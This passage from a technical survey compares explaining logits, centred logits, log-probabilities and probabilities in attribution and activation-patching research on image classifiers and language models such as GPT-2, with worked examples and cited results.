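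They also compared two losses for training probes. The usual one, cross-entropy, uses the softmax. Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes its logit z through the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Adding 5 to every logit would raise all of these probabilities, so the loss penalises arbitrary shifts. The table shows the share of positive LRP credit on the right picture for four frozen networks, each trained differently.

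| Frozen network | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |

The two losses gave similar accuracy in tests with a newer type of network (77.2% and 77.6% for DINO). Two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and one that multiplies each input by its gradient, improved consistently only in networks designed to be interpretable. Switching the loss also changes the probe's probabilities, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from removing the arbitrary shift. The two equivalent probes are cleaner evidence because they differ only in that shift.

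The last layer of a language model has the same structure as a linear probe. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the hidden state, the list of numbers that encodes the prompt. The average logit is therefore the dot product of the average output vector and the hidden state (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). Unless the average output vector is zero, all the logits share an offset that depends on the prompt.

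Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, traced this offset to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network during training. At each step, the gradient for a token's output vector is the hidden state multiplied by the token's probability, or by its probability minus 1 if it is the correct token. Since the probabilities sum to 1, these gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent moves every vector in proportion to its gradient, so the average vector stays where it started. The widely used optimiser Adam scales each vector's step separately and enlarges the steps for rare tokens, so the steps no longer sum to zero and the average drifts.

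In their models, which had 125 to 760 million parameters and were built like GPT-2, the length of the average output vector was 63% to 82% of the individual vectors' average length. When they modified Adam to scale all tokens' steps equally, the figure fell to between 1% and 3%. The loss on new text changed by at most 0.06, so the models predicted text about as well without the large offset, which was mostly a by-product of the optimiser.

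### GPT-2's upside-down attributions

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that GPT-2's offset could reverse an explanation. They used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, to divide credit for a predicted token among the tokens before it. The credits add up to the value being explained, here the predicted token's raw logit, which was around −100. The total credit was negative for 99.5% of the examples, so the method was mostly dividing up the offset.

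The rankings were tested by erasing the tokens of 300 sentences one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. If a ranking is right, the probability of the predicted token falls sooner when the important tokens are erased first. With the raw logit as its target, AttnLRP passed this test on only 6% of sentences, while random rankings passed on 49%. A score so far below chance means the rankings contained information about importance but in reverse order.

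The fix was to use the centred logit, which is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. AttnLRP then passed on 99% of sentences. Chen and colleagues also used the probability to measure the effect of erasing tokens, because a raw logit can move in the opposite direction.

One reason some researchers still explain logits is that probability gradients almost vanish when the network gives one option nearly all the probability. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits in that case. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains the logits of language models partly for this reason, but acknowledges that it misses parts of the network that suppress an answer.

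### Centring sets a convention

A centred logit is the average of the logit differences between a token and every token in the vocabulary. Any offset that all the logits share cancels, so neither Adam's drift nor the kind of deliberate tampering described above can affect it. The centred logit is therefore a well-defined quantity to explain. However, a value of zero means only that the token's logit equals the average, and other choices of zero fit the same probabilities equally well.

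| Where zero is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| At the average logit (centred) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| At the highest logit | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Where the normalising term is zero | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

B's score is positive, zero or negative depending on the convention. Programs often subtract the highest logit so that the exponentials don't become too large for the computer to represent. Shifting the logits so that the normalising term is zero turns them into log-probabilities. Each convention subtracts a different function of the input, so an explanation of A's score can differ between conventions, even though the last three don't depend on the original offset.

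Some developers train models towards a particular offset by adding a term called z-loss, which penalises the square of the normalising term and so pushes the logits towards the log-probabilities. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that the average logit in such models was negative. When the normalising term is zero, the average must be negative, and with their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens it is −10.8 or lower. A model trained with z-loss and a model with centred logits can therefore give a token the same probability but very different logits.

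A centred logit is measured from the average logit, so its sign also depends on tokens that the model will almost never produce. Suppose the vocabulary contains a fourth token, D, with a logit of −7. Its probability is less than 0.0001, and it barely changes the other three probabilities. But it lowers the average logit from 1 to −1, so C's centred logit changes from −1 to 1. A tool that labelled positive values as support and negative values as opposition would change C's label from opposition to support when D was added.

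Compressing a model can be a practical reason to choose a different zero for its logits. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, stored the weights of a model's last layer with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. Before rounding, they subtracted various multiples of the average output vector from every token's vector, which left the predictions unchanged. They then compared the compressed model's predictions with the original's, using a standard measure on which 0 means identical. For Phi-4-mini, one rounding method gave a gap of 1.23 with the original weights, 0.81 after ordinary centring and 0.35 after subtracting four times the average. The best choice reverses the sign of the average logit and triples its size. Having the smallest weights of all these equivalent versions doesn't make the zero from ordinary centring the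 true one.

The argument does not apply to the uncapped logits in models that use soft-capping, which squeezes logits into a fixed range before the softmax. Shifting these logits changes the probabilities, so Kadav and colleagues had to restore the offset before capping in Gemma 4. Adding a constant to all the capped logits still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Even after centring, a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the centred target as measuring how much a part of the network raises a token's probability. Suppose the vocabulary in the earlier example, where A's logit rose by 1 and B's by 2, also contains 50,000 very unlikely tokens. The average logit hardly changes, so A's centred logit rises by almost 1 even though its probability falls.

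### Training a separate sigmoid score

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, propose giving each class a score whose zero point is set by training. They copy the final part of an image classifier, freeze the rest, and train the copy with a sigmoid and binary cross-entropy. The original softmax part still chooses the class, and the copy supplies the heatmap. Before drawing the heatmap, they set all negative weights to zero so it shows only evidence for the class.

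One of their tests keeps the highlighted regions of a picture and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the class drops, so a smaller drop is better. For the classifier ResNet-50 and a heatmap method called CAM, the drop shrank from 48.86% to 3.77% on pictures of cars and from 44.17% to 13.86% on birds. For VGG-16, another classifier, it grew from 31.45% to 43.58% on cars. In another test, on ImageNet, they counted how often the classifier named the object correctly and its heatmap also located it. With Grad-CAM, this score rose from 37.04% to 44.68% for VGG-16 but fell from 41.14% to 40.34% for ResNet-50.

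Much of the benefit depends on choices other than the sigmoid, such as removing negative weights. For ResNet-50 with CAM, the ImageNet score was 47.69% originally and 49.44% with the full method, but only 39.82% when the negative weights were kept. Having to remove them is awkward for a method meant to restore the meaning of positive and negative weights.

The training weights also matter. Because each picture belongs to one of 1,000 classes, Oh and Noh give a correct class 999 times the weight of an incorrect one. With equal weights, the ImageNet score for VGG-16 with Grad-CAM fell from 44.68% to 9.28%. Unlike a softmax logit of zero, a sigmoid score of zero has a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the weights the developer chooses. In an ideally trained sigmoid, zero means a 1 in 2 chance that the class is present if the weights are equal, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if they are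 999 to 1.

The sigmoid part is also a second classifier with its own weights, so it may rely on different features from the softmax part that chose the class. Its heatmap can therefore explain the sigmoid score accurately and still be wrong about why the original classifier chose "dog" over "wolf".

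## How does the choice of output quantity change an input attribution?

Simple formulas relate the gradients of a logit, a log-probability and a probability. They show when attributions for the three must agree and when they can disagree, even in sign.

### The three gradients

Write z_A for A's logit and ∇z_A for its gradient, the list of rates at which the logit changes as each part of the input changes. A's log-probability is its logit minus the normalising term:

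log p_A = z_A − ln(Σ e^z_s), where the sum runs over every option s.

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its contents divided by the contents, so the gradient of the normalising term is

(Σ e^z_s × ∇z_s) ÷ (Σ e^z_s) = Σ p_s × ∇z_s.

This is the average of all the logit gradients, with each option weighted by its probability. Therefore

∇log p_A = ∇z_A − Σ p_s × ∇z_s.

A probability is e raised to the power of the log-probability, so the chain rule gives

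∇p_A = p_A × ∇log p_A.

For any one input, p_A is a single positive number, so multiplying all the rates by it doesn't change their order or signs. The gradients of the probability and the log-probability therefore rank the words of one prompt identically. The logit's gradient can rank them differently, because the average that the log-probability subtracts varies from word to word.

### Compared with what?

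Suppose the logits of A, B and C start at 2, 1 and 0, and strengthening one word in the prompt raises them at rates of 1, 0 and 5 per unit. After one unit, they are 3, 1 and 5.

| Explanation target | What A is compared with | Rate at the start | Change after one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's logit | Nothing | +1 | +1 |
| A's logit minus B's | B | +1 | +1 |
| A's logit minus C's | C | −4 | −4 |
| A's centred logit | The plain average of all options | −1 | −1 |
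| A's log-probability | The average weighted by probability | −0.115 | −1.735 |
| A's probability | The same weighted average | −0.077 | −0.548 |

The word raises A's odds over B from 2.72 to 7.39, but it lowers A's probability from 0.665 to 0.117 because C gains far more. It therefore counts as support for A in explaining why the model prefers A to B, and as opposition in explaining why the model would answer A at all.

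The weighted average includes A itself. Separating A from its rivals gives

∇log p_A = (1 − p_A) × (∇z_A − Σ α_s × ∇z_s),

where the sum now covers only the rivals and α_s is the softmax over them. Here α is 0.731 for B and 0.269 for C. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, called the expression in the second bracket the weighted contrast. They proved that several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, produce it, up to scale, when they explain the probability.

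A log-probability therefore behaves like a logit difference with a blended foil, where the foil is the alternative we compare the output against. The blend depends on the model's probabilities, so it changes with the input. In the example, C makes up 98% of the blend after the full unit.

### When the model is almost certain

The factor 1 − p_A makes the gradient shrink as the model becomes certain of A, which researchers call saturation. Suppose A has a probability of 0.99 and B has 0.01, so their logits differ by 4.6. An input word that raises this difference at a rate of 1 raises A's log-probability at a rate of only 0.01 and its probability at 0.0099. If A instead had a probability of 0.01, its log-probability would rise at a rate of 0.99 and its probability still at 0.0099. The probability's gradient is therefore small when p_A is near 0 or 1, while the log-probability's is small only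 when p_A is near 1.

The word can be important even if its gradient is tiny. If it contributes 5 nats to the difference, erasing it lowers the difference to −0.4 and A's probability to 0.40. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only the effect of small changes around the current input.

Saturation shrinks the gradients of all the words in a prompt by the same factor, so the words keep their ranking unless the gradients become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Saturation matters more when a researcher averages over many prompts, because the prompts where the model is certain contribute almost nothing to the average.

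### Averages, large changes and paths

The probability and the log-probability can rank words differently once an explanation combines several inputs. Suppose the words u and v appear in two prompts.

| | A's probability | Log-probability gradient (u, v) | Probability gradient (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.90 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.090, 0.270 |
| Second prompt | 0.01 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.010, 0.002 |
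| Average | | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.050, 0.136 |

Within each prompt, both targets rank u and v in the same order. Averaged across the prompts, u matters more for the log-probability and v matters more for the probability, because the probability gives much more weight to the prompt where A is already likely.

When erasing a word changes the output a lot, the choice between log-probability and probability also alters the relative sizes of effects within a single prompt. Adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability, so an increase moves the probability further than a decrease of the same size in nats. If A starts at a probability of 0.2, erasing one word might lower its log-probability by 1.5 nats, and its probability would fall to 0.045. Erasing another might raise its log-probability by 1 nat, and its probability would rise to 0.544. The second erasure changes the probability more, although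 the first changes the log-probability more.

Integrated Gradients assigns credit to each part of the input by adding up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. In principle, the credits sum to the total change in the target along that path. When the target is A's probability, the method in effect multiplies each log-probability gradient by A's probability at that point, so the parts of the path where A is likely count for more.

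Nguyen used this method to explain OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 questions. This language model routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. For each pair of targets, the rank correlation between their orderings of the prompt's tokens (1 means identical) was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and the probability. The log-probability and the probability always agree at a single point, but after integration they agreed least of the three pairs.

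Some of that disagreement may be numerical error. The model can switch sub-networks along the path, which adds jumps that gradients don't capture. In a test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the credits for the logit missed the true total by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps.

### Shapley values on different scales

Shapley values come from game theory and don't need gradients. The method adds the words to a prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each word with its average effect on a score. The score can be answer A's probability, p, or its log-odds against all other answers, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the choice can reverse the ranking of the words.

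Suppose a prompt has three words, u, v and w. The Shapley value of u minus that of v is the output with u but not v minus the output with v but not u, averaged over the cases with and without w.

| Words present | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| u | −4 | 0.018 |
| v | −6 | 0.002 |
| u and w | 0 | 0.500 |
| v and w | 1 | 0.731 |

On the log-odds scale, u is ahead of v by 2 without w and behind by 1 with it, so u's value is 0.5 higher. On the probability scale, u is ahead by 0.016 without w and behind by 0.231 with it, so its value is 0.108 lower. The order reverses because two very unlikely outcomes can differ greatly in log-odds but only slightly in probability.

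Another possible score is how closely the whole output distribution matches the one from the full prompt. A word that swaps the probabilities of B and C would receive attribution even though it doesn't change the probability of A. This score can measure how much a word shaped the prediction as a whole, but it can't show whether the word supported a particular answer.

Testing an attribution against a different output from the one it explains can distort the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced Grad-ELLM, which explains the logit of the next token. The paper tested it by randomly blanking words according to their credits and measuring how much the whole distribution changed. A word that only rearranges the probabilities of other tokens would affect this measure without affecting the logit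 that Grad-ELLM explains. Nguyen recommends that a test measure the same score that the attribution explains.

Software can also change the target without the user noticing. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers built with PyTorch usually leave out the softmax, so many tools apply Integrated Gradients to logits, although its inventors meant it for probabilities.

### Evidence from image classifiers

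Wang and Wang tested four targets on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and nine classifiers: the logit, the weighted contrast, the logit minus the average of the other classes' logits, and the logit minus the highest of the other classes' logits. They changed each pixel slightly in the direction given by the target's gradient. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment after correcting an equation and the reported size of the changes. In both studies, following the gradient of the weighted contrast or of the difference from the highest other logit raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. In the replication, following the other two gradients mainly raised the logit.

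Subtracting the plain average from the raw logit barely changed the Grad-CAM heatmaps for a classifier of 200 bird species. The subtraction helped far more with GPT-2, whose logits shared a large offset. The bird classifier probably had little offset to remove, because Eriksson and colleagues trained it with a form of gradient descent that, unlike Adam, does not create one.

Using the strongest rival as the foil is simple, but it leaves out every other class and gives the top two species exactly opposite heatmaps. In one picture, the weighted contrast revealed that the bird's head supported the third most likely species more than the first, which the strongest-rival heatmap did not show.

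In another experiment, Wang and Wang used pictures in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for or against that species and blurred the rest. They then measured the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability, which was 0.290 before blurring.

| Regions kept | Logit as target | Probability as target |
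|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the second species | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Evidence against it | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With the logit as the target, the supposed evidence against the species supported it slightly more than the evidence for it did. The replication found a small difference in the right direction for the logit (0.461 and 0.402) and again a much larger one for the probability (0.759 and 0.199). The test measures a relative probability, so it favours explanations that target it. Wang and Wang accept that logit heatmaps locate the object better, and they recommend choosing the target to suit the question.

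These tests don't reveal what caused a prediction. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) made the cause known by training classifiers to output a chosen wrong class whenever a picture contained a trigger pattern. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of a picture with the trigger, then replaced the top-ranked ones with pixels from the clean picture. If the ranking is good, this removes the trigger and the classifier stops outputting the chosen wrong class.

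One study compared nine methods on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to stop more attacks when applied to probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Methods based on plain gradients had mixed results at stopping attacks, but they located the trigger better with logits. Integrated Gradients may work better with logits because a probability often changes along only a short part of the path from the baseline to the input, so most of the attribution comes from that part.

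The difference between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the softmax spreads probability more evenly when there are more classes. That explanation is weak for a classifier that is confident of the trigger's class, and the datasets also differ in image size and content. The benchmark shows that no single target suits every method, but it covers only image classifiers.

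### Choosing a foil for a language model

A language model's choice among tens of thousands of tokens involves many distinctions at once, including grammar, topic and tone. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary gradient explanation attributed most of this prediction to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". When they explained why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog". When the alternative was "walking", it highlighted "stop".

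"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" adapted three attribution methods by subtracting the output for a foil (an alternative token) from the output for the predicted token before computing the credits. It tested them on sentences with known grammatical evidence, such as "teenagers" for choosing "themselves" over "herself". The contrastive versions generally identified this evidence better than the original methods, especially when it was far from the predicted word.

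In a separate study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With ordinary explanations, their accuracy was 64.0% for one method and 63.1% for another, and contrastive versions raised it to 65.6% and 64.6%. These gains are statistically significant but small, and the students were shown both words, so they did not have to find the alternative word themselves.

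Yin and Neubig also grouped foils that produced similar explanations. When the target was "black", one group contained colours such as "white" and "red", and another contained words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". Comparing the target with a single foil explains why the model preferred it to only one of these kinds of alternative, and averaging over the whole vocabulary mixes the explanations together.

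A good foil is harder to find when a model makes a mistake in a long answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures of Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1.

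| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a suitable foil |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

In one case, the smallest model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden them. With " and" as the foil, the attribution gave the word "commas" in the instruction no credit against the comma in that model, although it did in a larger one. On every benchmark except MATH, input credits alone revealed a pattern in most cases with a suitable foil. The researchers could not explain many of the MATH errors, even after tracing credit through the network's layers.

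The results apply only to the minority of failures for which Tan and colleagues could find a suitable foil. Attributing a log-probability instead would cover the rest, because it needs no hand-picked foil, but it would explain why the model wrote the wrong token rather than why it failed to write the right one.

### An exact rule for large changes

Erasing part of a prompt is often too large a change for gradients to describe accurately. In the running example, A's log-probability changes by −1.735, but the gradient at the start predicts a change of −0.115 and the gradient at the end predicts −3.451.

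*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-text marker replaces the words to be explained. The response stays fixed, and the method accounts for the whole difference in its log-probability between the two runs. It uses the slope of a secant, the straight line between the two runs, instead of a gradient, which is the slope of the curve at one point.

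For the softmax, the method first computes a number ℓ for each option:

ℓ_s = (change in p_s) ÷ (change in ln p_s).

If the probability doesn't change, ℓ_s is the probability itself. Dividing each ℓ by their total gives weights that add up to 1.

| Option | Probability before | Probability after | ℓ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.117 | 0.316 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.113 |
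| C | 0.090 | 0.867 | 0.343 | 0.462 |

The change in A's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is 0.425 × 1 + 0.113 × 0 + 0.462 × 5 = 2.735, so the result is 1 − 2.735 = −1.735, which exactly matches the actual change. The increase in A's logit contributes +0.575, and the increase in C's logit contributes −2.310.

The rule is exact because each change in probability equals ℓ_s times the change in log-probability. The change in log-probability is the logit change minus the change in the normalising term. The changes in probability sum to zero, so the change in the normalising term is the average of the logit changes weighted by ℓ. The formula has the same form as the gradient of a log-probability, but its weights depend on both runs.

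DeltaTrace applies similar rules backwards through every layer, so the credits for the words add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. When two quantities that the network multiplies together both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, but other splits would give the same total. The credits could also change if the words were replaced with something other than the end-of-text marker.

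Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. One test erases words in order of importance and measures how quickly the response's log-probability falls. DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 tasks. On the maths problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, the next best method (lower is better).

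Another test was whether the methods found the passages that contained the answer. On four tasks that involve following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 87.8% of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 79.4% for the next best method. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, it found all the supporting sentences in 85.4% of examples, slightly below AttnLRP's 87.5%. When the prompt asked for eight separate items, DeltaTrace found only 13.6% of the evidence, but this was still the highest of the seven methods.

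The erasure test favours DeltaTrace because it uses the same end-of-text marker and log-probability that the method is built around. The evidence-finding results are more independent of these choices. The experiments support DeltaTrace's way of handling large changes, but they do not show that log-probability is the best quantity to explain, because none of them used a logit difference or a probability as the target.

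## Which internal parts look important under each quantity?

Researchers study a network's internal parts, as well as the prompt, to find out how it works out its answer. These parts are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. The standard experiment changes what one part computes and measures how the output changes. Researchers must choose a number to represent the output, and a part that looks important under one choice can look irrelevant under another.

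### Copying one activation between two runs

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the experiment with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 small continues it with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and save its activations.
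2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.

If the answer shifts from "John" towards "Mary" in the third run, the copied activation carried information about which name was repeated. The experimenter then repeats this for every other part. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so parts that handle only those facts compute the same thing in both runs, and copying their activations changes nothing.

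Nanda measures the output as Mary's logit minus John's. Researchers usually rescale this difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the original run scores 1. If the difference is 3 in the original run and −3 in the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to 0 reverses half the drop and scores 0.5. In GPT-2 small, the relevant information is at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the end of the prompt around layers 7 and 8.

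### Adding to a running sum

Each head and MLP adds a vector to a running sum called the residual stream. The final sum is the hidden state, and its dot product with a token's output vector gives that token's logit. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so Mary's logit, and the difference between Mary's logit and John's, can each be split into one contribution from each part. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. A normalising step rescales the sum just before the logits are computed, so the contributions add up to the logit only if the researcher holds that scale fixed.

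Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. An early head may write nothing useful to the output directly but still affect which name a later head copies. Activation patching includes this effect because the later parts of the network recompute their outputs after the patch.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue from this structure that logit differences are the natural unit for measuring a part's effect. They imagine a part that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour whatever the other parts do, but the effect on Mary's probability depends on all the other parts.

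They also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by 7.39. If its probability starts at 0.135, it rises to 0.536, a gain of 40 points. If it starts at 0.99, it rises to 0.999, a gain of about 1 point.

A plot of probabilities exaggerates changes that happen when the model is close to switching answers. Heimersheim and Nanda patched successive layers of GPT-2 medium on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference appeared as a jump in the probability of the right answer. The probability and log-probability then saturated, although the logit difference could still grow. The right answer's rank among all tokens jumped earlier, around layer 15, and showed none of the other changes. Someone looking for the layer that "recalls" Paris could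 therefore choose a different layer depending on which quantity they plotted.

Near-linearity also makes possible a faster method called attribution patching. It estimates each part's effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the output, so the parts don't need separate runs. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch is a much larger change.

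As with input attributions, a gradient can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. If Mary's probability is 0.03 in the corrupted run and a patch raises her log-odds by 4, the gradient estimate of the gain in probability is 0.12, while the true gain is 0.60.

### Heads that work against the right answer

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of metric changes the results. They patched GPT-2 small's attention heads one at a time on 500 prompts like the one about John and Mary. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already mapped the heads involved in this task, including two that work against the right answer.

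When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected both of these opposing heads using the logit difference or KL divergence (a comparison of whole distributions, explained below), but only one using probability. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, and since probabilities can't be negative, no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a head had to lower the probability by 0.027 to be detected. The missed head lowered it by 0.022. If every prompt behaved like the average, that would be a fall from 0.03 to 0.008, which cuts the odds of the original answer almost fourfold.

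| How they corrupted the prompt | Probability of the original answer | Opposing heads found using probability | Found using the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the second "John" | 0.13 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John" replaced with "Mary" | 0.03 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All names replaced with unrelated ones | 0.0005 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The lower the probability starts, the less an opposing head can reduce it, which makes the head's effect harder to detect. Adding noise leaves the starting probability higher than swapping names does, but Zhang and Nanda advise against noise where a swap is possible, because it gives the network inputs unlike anything in its training. With noise, a head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt it.

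The choice of metric also changed where factual recall seemed to occur in the network. Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower paired with one about the Colosseum. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject's name with that at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using the logit difference |
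|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

An influential hypothesis holds that the network retrieves a fact at the last token of the subject. The evidence for this looks strong when measured by probability but weak when measured by the logit difference, which even ranks the middle tokens above the last subject token when noise is used. Nobody knows the correct ratio of importance between these tokens, so the experiment shows that the conclusion depends on the metric but not which metric is right.

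Changing the metric can't make up for a poor choice of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, whichever metric they used. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three heads with almost every combination of metric and corruption method.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels effects that the two answers share. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would raise Mary's logit, and probably her probability, without favouring Mary over John. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, although they advise calculating several, since that takes little compute compared with running the network. They consider a single logit less principled because its zero point is arbitrary, a problem that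 centring reduces.

### Damage that looks like recovery

The logit difference can improve because a patch breaks the network. In the corrupted run, "John" has the higher logit, so the difference starts well below zero. A patch that wiped out all the information in the logits would make every token equally likely and bring the difference to zero, which, as Nanda notes, counts as restoring 50% of the original behaviour. A patch that halves every logit moves the difference from −3 to −1.5, which is 25% of the way to the clean run's +3, although the network still ranks all the tokens as before.

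The complete failure is visible in the probability of "Mary". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, uniform output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.00002, far below the 0.03 it had in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers whenever a logit difference improves.

They list log-probability as safe from this kind of false positive, but one of Nanda's examples is an exception. Suppose the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum, and "Rome" has a logit of 100 while every other token has 0. Suppose a patch then destroys the network's knowledge of Rome and adds nothing about Paris.

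| Metric | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Paris's logit minus Rome's | −100 | 0 |
| Paris's log-probability | −100 | −10.8 |
| Paris's probability | About 0 | 0.00002 |
| Paris's logit minus Berlin's | 0 | 0 |

The first two metrics improve enormously, although the patched network has no information about where the Eiffel Tower is. The log-probability is misleading here because Paris started out less likely than a random token. In the John and Mary experiment, the log-probability would have fallen, correctly indicating damage. Nanda suggests that comparing Paris with Berlin, a city that neither prompt calls for, may be the most principled choice in such cases.

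### Everything outside the pair

Suppose the logits are 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the", and a head adds 3 to both names. Mary's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.79, but her logit still exceeds John's by 2, so the head gets no credit under the logit difference. That is correct for studying how the network tells the two people apart, but it seriously understates the head's role in producing the answer "Mary", because without this head the network would most likely have written "the".

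A logit difference can also change a great deal while the answer stays very unlikely. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers and a patch raises Mary's logit minus John's from −10 to −7, Mary's probability is still below 0.001, and users would see almost no change in the output.

But four contributions of that size would together bring the difference to 2 and Mary's probability to 0.88. A search that scored each part alone by probability could miss all four, whereas one that used the logit difference would score them equally. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures that are roughly linear in the logits when exploring a network. They accept accuracy as a test of a finished explanation because, they note, whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what matters at that stage.

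### When to compare whole distributions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, take its log-probability in the original run minus its log-probability in the altered run. KL divergence is the average of these differences, weighted by the original probabilities:

KL = Σ p_original × (ln p_original − ln p_altered).

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the change in the running example that added 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's, it is

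0.665 × 0.310 − 0.245 × 0.690 + 0.090 × 1.310 = 0.155 nats.

The result includes C, which a comparison of A with B would leave out. It doesn't show whether the change helped or hurt A.

KL divergence is useful when the task has no natural pair of answers to compare, or when researchers want to know whether a circuit behaves like the full network. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Suppose researchers find half of the heads that help with the right answer and none of those that work against it. The circuit's logit difference may match or even exceed the full network's, making the explanation look complete. KL divergence counts any departure from the full network's output as an error, even one that favors the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note a drawback, which is that it also counts variation unrelated to the task.

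Recent papers match the metric to the question. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the logit difference for choosing between two names. For a prompt about a war that began in 1741, many end years are correct, so it subtracts the total probability of the other years from the total for all later years. It then uses KL divergence to check how closely each circuit reproduces the full model's output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also chooses between logit and probability differences by task, and finds that KL divergence leads to similar conclusions.

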